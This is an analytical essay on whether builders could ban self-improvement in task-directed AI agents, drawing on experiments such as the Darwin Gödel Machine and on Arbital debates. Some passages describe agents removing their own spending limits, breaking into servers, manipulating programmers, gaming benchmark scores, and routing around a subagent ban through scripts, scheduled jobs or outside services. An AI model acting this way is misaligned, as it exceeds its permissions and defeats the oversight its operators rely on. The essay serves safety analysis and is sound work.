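Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, ranks similar changes by typical risk. Yang rates revising a single answer as low risk, changing skills as moderate, changing weights as high, and changing the procedure that produces the improvements as up to very high. The paper is a design proposal without experiments, and its ranking can be wrong in a particular case, since a saved note can do more harm than a change of weights. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, cite a test in which agents' false memories of having permission were linked to unauthorised actions.

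### Five places to draw the line

A rule against self-improvement could depend on which part of the system changes, whether the change outlasts the task, whether it helps on other tasks, whether the builders still understand the methods, or whether a person approved it. In the bug-fixing job, a rule based on any one of these criteria would forbid something harmless and allow something dangerous.

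| What the rule forbids | A harmless act it forbids | A dangerous act it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model's weights | Adjusting the weights slightly while reading the catalogue's manual, then restoring them | Editing the scaffold to remove the agent's own spending limit |
| Changes that outlast the task | Noting which folder holds the sample records | Learning to break into the library's server, doing it, then erasing the new ability |
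| Changes that help on other tasks | Writing a script that searches code efficiently | Writing a program that defeats the access controls on this one server |
| Methods the builders don't understand | Learning from an example in the bug report | Training a far more capable successor by a standard method on a huge computing cluster |
| Changes that no person approved | Correcting a typo in its own notes | Removing the spending limit in an edit that an engineer approves without noticing |

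### Which part changes

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, list five things an AI could improve: its weights, its training data, its objective (the score it trains towards), its architecture (the layout of its network) and its code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. A model that trains on its own answers also changes its data, and one that grades those answers as well changes its objective. Recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs ever more capable versions of itself, would change all five, and they regard it as still theoretical. Builders could use this list to decide what to lock, but it has no category for a call to a stronger model.

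The simplest rule would lock only the weights. This looks like a natural border, because a model normally learns from a conversation without changing its weights. But Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that reading a text affects a model's output in the same way as leaving the text out and changing some of the weights. In the simplest case, one layer of the model multiplies its input a by a weight W. If reading the text changes the input from a to a′, then

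W × a′ = (W + ΔW) × a, where ΔW = W × (a′ − a)/a

If the weight W is 2, changing the input from a = 3 to a′ = 4 raises the output from 6 to 8. Keeping the input at 3 and raising the weight to about 2.67 also gives 8. In a real model, W is a large matrix, and the equivalent weight change is different for each word the model processes. Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to more realistic models in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*.

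The computer never carries out this change, so a rule could still forbid only actual changes to the weights. But a change to the weights could also have given a model anything it picks up from a text. The reverse may not be true, because training may produce abilities that no text would bring out.

Some systems change their weights as they read. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests models that take one small training step after each chunk of a document and return to their original weights before the next document. A rule against changing weights would forbid an agent from reading the catalogue's manual this way, even though the change would last only until it finished reading.

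The same rule would not cover the scaffold. Live-SWE-agent can take at most 250 steps and spend at most $3 on each bug. An agent that could edit the code enforcing such limits could remove them without changing the model's weights.

Builders could protect the scaffold too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as its weights plus its scaffold, which includes memory, so saving a lasting note would change the agent. It's less clear whether writing a script would. Xia and colleagues define a tool as any script the agent can run. They describe tool-writing as the agent evolving its own scaffold, but also say the mechanism leaves the underlying scaffold unchanged.

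Even if the rule protected every part of the agent, it would not cover what the agent builds elsewhere. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* lists ways in which an agent without access to its own code might still get the code it prefers, such as breaking into the computer it runs on or building a subagent that already has that code. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, notes more generally that implementing new capabilities doesn't require "self modification". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that improvement can also be spread across AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, without any single AI rewriting itself.

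### Whether the change outlasts the task

Several recent definitions of self-improvement depend on whether the system keeps the change. Ren and colleagues count only lasting changes to the weights or scaffold, which excludes the conversation state that an agent usually discards at the end of a job. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) similarly requires that the system keep its modifications and use the revised version afterwards.

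Gong and colleagues use an example of two coding agents to illustrate why it matters whether an agent keeps what it learns. Both agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and doesn't save it, while the other saves it as a skill, receives a high score for the job, and uses it again in later work. A model trained on records of that work may then learn the same shortcut.

This rule suits a task-directed AI because a system that returns to its original state after each job can't accumulate ability across jobs. Xia and colleagues already discard the improved Live-SWE-agent after every task, although they suggest saving its tools as skills in future.

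But the rule sets no limit on what the agent gains during the job. The tools that Live-SWE-agent wrote and then lost raised the share of bugs it fixed from 62% to 76% in one test on 50 problems. A more capable agent could train itself to break into the library's server and copy the records it wants. It could then restore its old weights before finishing, so that it ended the job no more able than it began. An agent could gain more on a longer job before the rule applied.

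The rule would also forbid the note about the sample records, so the agent would have to look for them every time. Allowing notes but forbidding skills might not solve this, because the two overlap. Ren and colleagues treat a skill as a stored, reusable update to the agent, which can be a tool, a workflow, a memory entry or new weights. A note that lists the steps for reading a MARC record fits that description.

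### Whether it helps on other tasks

A task-directed AI needs only the abilities its job requires, so builders might allow changes that help with that job and forbid changes that would help with other jobs. Live-SWE-agent's instructions allow it to write tools that aren't general, and the MARC program is useful for little except library records. But the agent also wrote a search script that skips irrelevant folders and shows only the first 20 matches. The rule would forbid this script because it would help with almost any bug.

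The rule may be impossible to follow in training. As Yudkowsky pointed out, general intelligence doesn't come in separate parts, so a model trained on the catalogue's code would probably get better at other code too. The rule would also allow a program that defeats the access controls on one specific server, because that program would be useless anywhere else.

A narrower rule would forbid only gains that make the system better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Yudkowsky's early writing on "seed AI", which defined recursive self-improvement as expanding a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on a task. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes between whether the system acts better, whether the change helps a later learner, and whether the new training procedure is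 more effective than the old one.

For the bug-fixing agent, the MARC program is an improvement in the first sense because it helps the agent do the job. Notes that help train another agent are an improvement in the second sense. A better method for choosing which notes to train on would be an improvement in the third. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly uses "recursive" for a lasting change that affects how the system produces its next improvement.

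This narrower rule targets the runaway process that many people fear, but a single large gain can be dangerous even if it doesn't lead to another. An agent that sends its problem to a far stronger model can suddenly do much more, and the rule would allow this because the agent's way of improving itself hasn't changed. The rule would, however, forbid a faster way of running tests, since the agent could use it to test changes to itself.

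### Whether the builders still understand the methods

Yudkowsky's known-algorithm criterion depends on whether people still understand the algorithm. When Christiano questioned the category of self-modification in the comments under the Arbital page, Yudkowsky replied that people could describe a neural network as "improving itself" during gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error. But he didn't think this had to count, because it doesn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. Weston and Foerster, by contrast, list gradient descent as the classic form of self-improvement.

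Yudkowsky wanted builders to avoid using AI to design AI where this would make important internal processes very hard to understand. He thought the restriction would matter only if an organisation with large resources, and perhaps a lead in algorithms, could follow it without falling behind a smaller rival that didn't.

This criterion is the closest of the five to the purpose of a ban, because people can monitor a system better if they understand it. The classifier that guesses a book's language would pass because the agent trains it by a familiar method, but a training method that the agent invented and nobody could understand would fail.

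Builders may understand how a system learns without understanding what it has learned. Yudkowsky wanted them to understand both, since he assumed that the AI's representations would be transparent enough for people to monitor its thoughts. The training method for language models is well known, but Dherin and colleagues describe the mechanisms that let a model learn from examples in a prompt as still largely unknown. A strict version of the criterion would therefore forbid even the mildest act on the list, learning from an example in the bug report.

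A looser version that requires only a known training method would let the agent use that method to train a far more capable successor on a huge computing cluster. By itself, the criterion would therefore restrict how builders get a powerful system without limiting how powerful it becomes.

The last comment on the Arbital page describes an agent whose builders give it an initial set of features, the patterns it uses to describe data. The agent is good at finding new features and training itself on them, and over time it replaces the original set with much better ones. The commenter thought such an agent might even reach general intelligence. Since this isn't self-modification "in the classic sense", the commenter asked where it fits in Yudkowsky's scheme, but nobody replied.

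In the catalogue example, the agent might start by describing books by author, date and language, and end up using thousands of unnamed features. Its learning algorithm would stay the same, so it would pass the looser version. But its builders could no longer expect a concept such as "book" to stay where they had found it, which was one of the benefits Yudkowsky saw in a known-algorithm agent. The criterion therefore seems meant to exclude this agent. Builders couldn't simply ban systems that find their own features, because neural networks do this during ordinary training. They could train the network and stop its learning before giving it the job, but this would replace the criterion with a rule about when the system learns.

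### Whether a person approved it

A rule based on approval would leave the judgement about any change to a person. Weston and Foerster argue more broadly for keeping people involved. They think building AI to improve itself without people is neither the fastest nor the safest way to superintelligence, and they propose "co-improvement" instead. People and AI would do AI research together, from choosing problems and making benchmarks to designing experiments and analysing errors, and each would get better at it.

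They expect joint research by people and AI to be faster because the two are currently good at different things, and because past advances took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends. They expect it to be safer because people could steer the work at each stage, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a version of the goal that ignores human needs. They want developers to measure how well AI collaborates on research and train it to collaborate, much as they already do with coding.

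Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, gives some support to their view. It could rewrite its own rules of thumb for solving problems. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its results and removed unproductive rules by hand. Yudkowsky cited Eurisko on Arbital as a system that achieved some self-improvement but left all the control problems to Lenat.

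Weston and Foerster offer arguments but no experiments, and they don't propose a limit on capability. They expect AI to take on more of the research as it advances, and successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. If so, people would approve more and more changes while understanding them less and less. Weston and Foerster could answer that people's knowledge would grow too, since co-improvement is meant to benefit both sides, but they don't show that it would grow fast enough.

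If the rule were that the bug-fixing agent needed approval for every change, an engineer might spend more time approving corrections to its notes than working on the bug. If she approved changes in bulk to save time, she might miss an edit to the scaffold that removed the spending limit. Arbital's list of ways to get different code includes manipulating the programmers into making the change, and this rule would count the result as approved.

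Builders could combine these rules, for example by allowing any temporary change and requiring approval for anything the agent keeps. The agent could then write its MARC program without approval and would need permission only to save it as a skill, but it could also break into the server as long as it erased the new ability afterwards. If the builders forbade every change that broke any of the five rules, the agent couldn't even learn from the bug report.

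The builders could also limit how much more the system can do at the end of a task than at the start, however it gained the ability. This would cover a call to a stronger model, which rules about the agent's own parts miss. But the builders would have to measure capability gains while the agent is still working, including gains from something as ordinary as a script.

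## How much can an agent improve without any change to its model?

A ban on changing a model's weights would be easier to check than most rules against self-improvement, because people can compare the weights before and after a job. But it would let the agent rewrite its scaffold. Several research groups have measured how much this improves an agent by freezing the model and letting only the scaffold change. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, the scaffold is a folder of source code, so people can read each change before it runs. They can't tell from the code how capable the new version is, so the groups rely mostly on benchmarks.

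### A coding agent that edits its own program

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most detailed of these experiments in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a real agent, so they tested each change instead.

They started with one simple agent, which ran on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing a file or overwriting all of it. The system then repeated four steps 80 times:

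1. It picks a parent from an archive of every working agent so far.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement, in the form of a bug report.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt up to 200. Every agent that still works joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

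The chance of picking a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working agents it has already produced. If its score is α and it has n such offspring, its weight is

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no offspring and 0.1 with four. An agent that solves 20% and has no offspring has a weight of 0.047, so the system still picks weak agents occasionally. This was useful because the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored lower than its parent.

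On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the best agent's higher score on the 50 tasks is probably partly due to luck or overfitting.

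The changes were mostly ordinary engineering. The agents gave themselves tools to view selected lines and replace a single passage. They also began retrying when a patch was empty or changed only test files, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system to find out which parts mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
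|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping only the latest agent removed almost all of the gain, because about half or more of the changes produced an agent that could no longer edit code, and one bad change made later progress harder. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps of 8 to 10 points in that column are unlikely to be due to chance.

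The version in which the starting agent makes every change is the most relevant to a ban, because that agent never rewrites itself and only builds other agents. This version still achieved about 60% of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. A rule that stopped an agent from editing its own program but let it write programs for other agents would therefore have allowed most of the improvement.

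Zhang and colleagues warn that a system optimising a measurable score may raise it without solving the underlying problem, and they saw an agent do this in a side experiment.

### Whether the gains carry over

The model that proposed changes for the SWE-bench run had access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so a high score might have come from fitting the agent to those tests. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by running the best agents, without further changes, with other models and on other benchmarks.

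| Where the agent developed | Where they tested it | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

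The agent from SWE-bench also worked well with a newer Claude model. With the starting scaffold, the newer model did no better than the old one, but with the improved scaffold it solved three times as many tasks. A ban on changing weights would have prevented almost none of this improvement.

The Polyglot agent's scaffold carried over poorly to the two Claude models, adding only about one point for each, although Zhang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the gains generalise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the starting scaffold solved 32.0% of the exercises, more than o3-mini solved after the whole run of self-improvement. The scaffold may have helped o3-mini largely by making up for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

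The gains carried over between programming languages. An agent that developed only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that had practised on all of them. But all these tests involve writing code, so they don't show that the agents became better at anything else.

A later paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026), tested a cheaper way to choose which change to pursue than testing every candidate. It used a simple formula to predict how good a change will be from its parent's score and eight features of the edited code. The agents searched using 48 short programming problems, and the chosen agent was then scored on 100 problems not used in the search. Over twelve runs with GPT-4o, the formula led to agents that solved 87.0% of the unseen problems, against 84.2% when the prediction used only the parent's score. The difference measures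 the gain from choosing changes better, which is only part of what an agent gains by rewriting its scaffold.

### Collecting skills

An agent can also build up a library of reusable skills without changing its program. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents with and without such skills. Skills that people had written and checked raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points across three set-ups. When agents wrote their own skills in one session and fresh copies used them in another, the copies did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than agents with no skills.

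*FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, found the same weakness. The paper suggests this happened because the agent had to write a skill, load it and solve the task within 12 turns, so it spent effort on untested instructions. Skills that an agent keeps and corrects over many jobs might do better, but this benchmark doesn't cover them.

*Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly improves its own skills. Using GPT-6 Luna, the agent solved 45.5% of the SkillsBench tasks without skills and 42.9% with skills it wrote in one go. It solved 56.4% with skills written by people and 60.7% with the system's own skills. A version without the self-improvement step reached 55.9%, so that step added 4.8 points. Despite the average gain, the step lowered the score in three of the benchmark's eight subject areas, raised it in four and left one unchanged.

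A larger skill library helps only if the agent can find the right skill. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude solved 55.4% of tasks when the instructions told it to load every relevant skill, and 51.2% when it could decide for itself. It loaded skills in 62% of cases when they were already provided, and in 44% when it had to search a collection of 34,000.

*SkillOS* (2026) uses a small model to manage the library for a second, frozen model that does the work. Training the small model raised success on simulated household tasks by 7.9 points when the worker was a model of the same size, and by 9.5 points when it was the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A ban on changing the worker's weights would allow this, because only the small model is trained. The stronger worker gained more, which suggests that the method could become more valuable as models improve.

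### Do the gains level off?

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives a simple reason why an agent's gains must eventually shrink. An agent that starts at 20% and can't score above 100% can gain at most 80 points in total, so it can gain 5 points a round for at most 16 rounds.

With a frozen model, the agent's real ceiling may be much lower than 100%. But a new tool can let the agent make further changes. In one example, an agent writes and keeps a script that runs tests in isolation, which lets it check patches it couldn't check before. On this view, freezing the model guarantees that improvement will stop at some point, but the improvement before then could still be large or uneven.

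The argument depends on the frozen weights setting a final limit on improvement. That is doubtful for an agent that can write any program, because it could train a new model or call a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues note that their agents write Python and so could in principle rewrite the code that trains a model, a possibility the paper leaves for future work.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that gains levelled off when agents revised their own patches for 55 bugs over four rounds. With the stronger of two Claude models, the best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. But the agent stopped working on a bug after solving it, so later rounds had fewer and harder bugs left, which would also shrink the gains. The agents couldn't rewrite their scaffolds in this test. The choice of model made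 a large difference, with the stronger one solving 85–89% of the bugs and the weaker one 44–49%.

An analysis of 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company found that, in 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. A set of 9,395 programming sessions from before AI tools existed showed the same pattern, so it may only reflect how people edit code.

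Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed a test to settle this question but did not run it. The experiment would give one frozen model four scaffolds in turn. The model would have no tools in the first, could run tests in the second, could search code in the third, and could write and keep new tools in the fourth. If rewriting its scaffold lets an agent do more, the limit on what it can do should rise during a run only with the fourth scaffold.

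The Darwin Gödel Machine offers weaker evidence. Progress tapered off quickly when the starting agent made every change, but the full system kept finding better agents. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have gone further. Their rules for keeping the archive and picking parents also stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that an agent can rewrite the procedure that produces its next changes, which removes one of the fixed parts that might limit progress.

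### When the weights change too

According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, a new scaffold only helps an agent get closer to the limit set by its model, whereas a model that trains on its own text during use, like the one in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, can raise that limit. They add that AI companies' safety rules mostly tie new assessments to training, so an agent whose scaffold changes between training runs might not be reassessed.

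An agent with frozen weights can also work on the code that trains other models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a test in which Claude gets code that trains a small model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

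The rise from 3 to 52 comes from replacing one Claude model with another. It shows that a current model can do part of the work of building a successor very well, but not how much a single frozen model can gain by rewriting its own scaffold. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training.

Speeding up one step may also do little to speed up the whole project. Suppose that writing and running such code takes 40% of a project's time and becomes 52 times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/52, or about 0.61, of its original time, which makes it only about 1.6 times faster. Anthropic has met this problem. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and human review has become a bottleneck. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though the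 company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about 4 times as much output as without AI, and the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

The pace of progress in the models is harder to interpret. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, discusses Anthropic's estimates of how fast its models were improving on an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimated rate rose by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The higher estimate depends largely on the jump between two models released two months apart, and neither estimate shows how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research.

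Anthropic concluded in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. It rated the model's research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5 but "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers".

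## Would an AI find its way around a ban on self-improvement?

Coding agents can gain a lot by rewriting their scaffolds, but in the experiments that measured this, a program that people had set up prompted the agents to do it. A ban has to work when the builders want the agent to stay as it is. It will hold easily if the agent has no reason to improve itself. Some researchers expect an advanced AI to have a strong reason, and to look for another way to improve itself whenever its builders block one. Others doubt this, or doubt that a ban would matter.

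### Why more ability helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any AI able to foresee the results of its actions will try to improve itself. Such an AI compares actions by how well they serve its goal, and changing its own software or hardware is one kind of action. An AI that finds a better way of learning does better at everything afterwards. He wrote that these changes can bring huge benefits because they "last forever", so the AI has a strong motive to find them.

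Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines a strategy as convergent if the best plans for most briefly stated goals include it. Such goals include making paperclips, making diamonds and keeping a single button pressed. A more recent version of the argument, in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, is that whatever you want, you can probably achieve it better if you make yourself smarter.

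A draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to test the claim on an agent with randomly chosen desires. Such an agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. The paper finds no bias towards any other strategy on Bostrom's list, including self-improvement. So having goals isn't enough to make an agent want to improve. In a particular situation, though, becoming more capable may leave less to chance or open up more choices.

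Omohundro's argument holds only if the agent will use its new ability long enough to justify the effort of gaining it. An agent with an open-ended goal will, but for an agent with a bounded task, that depends on the size of the task and how much effort the improvement takes.

### When the builders close one route

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, Omohundro (2009) considered two ways to stop an AI from improving itself. The builders could put barriers around its code, but the AI would treat these as problems to solve. Or they could give it something like a revulsion to editing its code, but it might then build "proxy agents" to do the computations it couldn't do itself, or write a layer of software that runs on top of its own code and make all its changes there. Omohundro thought trying to prevent self-improvement was hopeless, and that researchers should accept it and make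 sure that self-improving systems behave well.

Yudkowsky didn't want the first powerful AIs to improve themselves as fast as they could, because he expected large jumps in ability between training and use to be one of the main reasons alignment might be hard. But he agreed that self-improvement would be difficult to prevent. According to Arbital, an advanced AI would by default search for ways to defeat a naive block.

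He called the general pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose scoring makes X the best plan. If the builders add a penalty meant to exclude X, the next-best plan may be X′, the most similar plan that doesn't trigger the penalty. For example, if an AI told to make people happy plans to give them heroin and the builders forbid that, it will probably find another drug or trick that works in much the same way.

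A ban on subagents could fail when an agent can't finish its task on time without them. Suppose a library asks an agent to fill in the missing language field in 40,000 catalogue records within five days. At 30 seconds a record, the agent would need almost 14 days on its own. Its best plan is to start 20 subagents, which would finish in about 17 hours, but its builders have forbidden it to start another agent.

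- **A script.** The agent writes a short program that sends each record to a language model and carries out whatever action the model proposes. The agent has started a program, which the rule allows, but the program chooses its own actions just as a subagent would.
- **A scheduled job.** The builders forbid scripts that call a language model. The agent then adds an entry to the computer's timetable so that 20 copies of its own program start at midnight. The operating system starts them, not the agent.
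- **A request to another service.** The builders forbid changes to the timetable. The agent uploads the records to an outside company, whose own agents do the work. Nothing new runs on the library's computer.

An agent can find its way around the ban without wanting to escape it. It ranks plans by whether they meet its deadline, and each new rule removes only the top-ranked plan, so it moves on to the next one.

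According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI finding its way around a ban is foreseeable under three conditions. The first is that the AI chooses plans for their results, or runs some other search that can reach plans similar to the banned one. The second is that its environment is too complicated for the builders to list every similar plan. The third is that the AI doesn't have a complete account of what the builders value in that environment. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because anyone can check all nine squares and see that no other square works like the centre. People and companies often meet all three conditions when a law forbids something profitable and they find a similar practice that barely complies.

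None of these conditions depends on the size of the task, so the problem can arise even with a bounded job. The catalogue job is small and has a deadline, but an agent with a command line and a network connection has an enormous number of ways to do it. Limiting the agent's surroundings helps more than limiting its goal. Yudkowsky therefore preferred a whitelist, which names the plans an AI may use, to a growing list of plans it may not. If the agent could only read a record and write to its language field, all three workarounds would fail. But it would miss the deadline, so the builders would have to allow more time or start the extra agents themselves.

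### Not looking for a way out

Yudkowsky's other answer was to build an AI that never looks for ways around the ban. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to get good results from an advanced AI. Builders can direct it, by making it want to do the right thing in some domain. They can limit it, by building it not to think or act in domains where its aims may be wrong. Or they can oppose it, by trying to stop it from succeeding when they expect it to act wrongly, as with a ban enforced by locks and monitoring.

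Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* holds that an AI and its operators should never come into conflict by design. Everything that happens inside the computer follows from what the builders made, so they shouldn't run a computation that looks for ways to outwit them. A plan that relies on the AI searching for a way onto the internet and finding none works only if the builders have thought of every way out. People have already imagined routes as strange as producing phone signals by controlling the pattern of the computer's memory use, but the dangerous routes are the ones nobody has imagined.

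Yudkowsky would still have disconnected the computer from the internet, but only as a fallback, just as a nuclear power plant has a concrete shell in case the core melts down.

To apply the principle to self-improvement, the builders would need an AI that either wants the ban, in the sense that it would keep to it even if it could easily get around it, or never makes plans about its own abilities. For limited AIs, Yudkowsky described the aim as "don't run the search" rather than making sure that the search gives the right answer.

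Effective bans on self-improvement and unrestricted subagents are hard to achieve, because fixing a problem in one place tends to move it elsewhere. Yudkowsky's example was a robot that fetches coffee. If its builders give it the added goal of shutting down when someone presses a button, it may still have reason to build a subagent to fetch the coffee. Keeping the robot from thinking about the button is also difficult, because any accurate model of the room will include it.

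The same difficulty is greater for a coding agent, because it has to understand software to do its job and its own scaffold is software. A search for ways to finish sooner will by default include ways to become faster, and the pressure for more ability may appear wherever the agent plans, uses its memory or chooses tools. The builders would have to let it look for faster ways to read the catalogue but not for faster versions of itself. Yudkowsky considered the general problem of running a useful search without the harmful searches inside it to be major and open.

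A ban on self-improvement is easier to enforce when the task is bounded, because the agent needs to think about fewer things and its builders can leave more out. An agent with an open-ended goal may need to consider almost anything, including itself.

### A small job may not be worth improving for

The payoff from self-improvement depends on how much work remains. Suppose an improvement takes C hours and makes the agent s times as fast, and the job would otherwise take L hours. The improvement saves time only if

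C + L/s < L, or L > C/(1 − 1/s)

If the agent needs 10 hours to double its speed, the improvement saves time only on jobs that would otherwise take more than 20 hours. Fixing a two-hour bug would take 11 hours instead of two, while the 333 hours of work on the catalogue would fall to about 177. With an open-ended goal, the amount of work has no limit, so any lasting improvement eventually makes up for the time spent on it, as Omohundro assumed.

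On a short job, an agent has little reason to train a new model but may still have reason to write a tool. If the tool takes six minutes to write and doubles the agent's speed, it saves time on any job that would otherwise take more than 12 minutes. This threshold will fall as AI systems get better at improving software, because each improvement will take less time to make.

The calculation assumes that the agent values its time and stops when the job is good enough. A maximiser would spend the 10 hours for even a tiny gain in its chance of success. A small task therefore weakens the motive only if the limit on effort already works.

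The agent must also ignore later jobs, or it will have a reason to improve itself. If it fixes 500 two-hour bugs over a year, the work takes 1,000 hours. Spending 10 hours on an improvement that halves the time per bug would save a net 490 hours. The company that runs the agent has this reason to improve it even if the agent ignores later jobs.

### Is self-modification a separate danger?

In comments on Arbital, Christiano doubted that self-modification differs meaningfully from AI systems designing AI. He expected the software that people use to design AI to improve until human help added nothing. He didn't see why self-modification would change the problem if people can control an agent that doesn't modify itself.

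Christiano then suggested that Yudkowsky might be worried about AI systems becoming very good at designing capable AI while remaining poor at making AI that people can control. He accepted that this would be dangerous, but said the danger would come from the designer's uneven abilities and would be the same whether the designer was working on itself or on a separate system.

Self-modification does differ in one way, because an AI might design new AI without being asked. Christiano replied that people have "already lost the game" once their AI does things they don't want, so a ban would come too late to help. He made an exception for the case where AI could improve extremely fast. A project's own AI might then create rivals that overpowered the project before anyone reacted, which could turn a local failure into a catastrophe.

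Yudkowsky answered that these were the scenarios that worried him. He thought that aligning an AI, like steering a rocket, is harder than giving it power. Evolution produced humans without solving any such control problem, and he expected AI algorithms that create other algorithms to help "not at all" with control. He therefore favored keeping to known methods, since builders' ways of monitoring an AI may not work on whatever it designs.

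Christiano found "not at all" too strong. He could see why control might lag behind capability. An AI can test whether a new design is more capable by running it, but it may need a human to judge whether the design is under control, and human judgement is slow and expensive. He thought there was a pretty good chance of working around this. If control is simply the harder problem, he argued, AI help would speed up both kinds of work and leave people with about the same chance as before. He granted that control becomes materially harder if it must keep pace through many rounds of design, since one failure can carry over into all later rounds. But he saw this as a difference of degree, and expected that people who could control one year's systems would not find the next year's much harder to control just because AI had helped design them.

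The dispute depends on whether methods of control carry over from one generation of AI to the next. This matters for small tasks as well as large ones, since an AI built for a small job could be just as hard to understand. Christiano's point that the game is already lost applies better to a powerful system with an open-ended goal. If the catalogue agent starts a forbidden helper, the library can notice and switch the helper off, provided it can't improve further. A ban could therefore stop a small failure from growing, even if it did nothing about a large one.

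His point also depends on an AI acting against its builders' wishes on purpose. A satisficer might build a second AI because that was the first adequate plan it found. Under a ban, that plan would at least not count as adequate.

### Improvement that happens outside the agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that it is misleading to picture AI improvement as a single agent rewriting itself. AI research consists of tasks, such as designing models, preparing data and testing, and AI can automate these one by one. Progress could then become recursive, with better AI speeding up the development of still better AI, without any agent changing itself. The results would be services that each do a particular job, including developing new services. Drexler concludes that strongly self-modifying agents lose their value as they become easier to build, because the world would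 already have very capable AI by other means.

Anthropic's use of Claude to write code partly fits this description. Engineers ask for the work, and the improvement reaches users as a new model rather than through a running agent modifying itself.

If Drexler is right, an agent has less reason to get around a ban, because improved versions come from outside the agent. He also holds that not all goals lead to the usual strategies for gaining power, and that optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. On that view, a service could translate a book extremely well without having any reason to get better at anything else.

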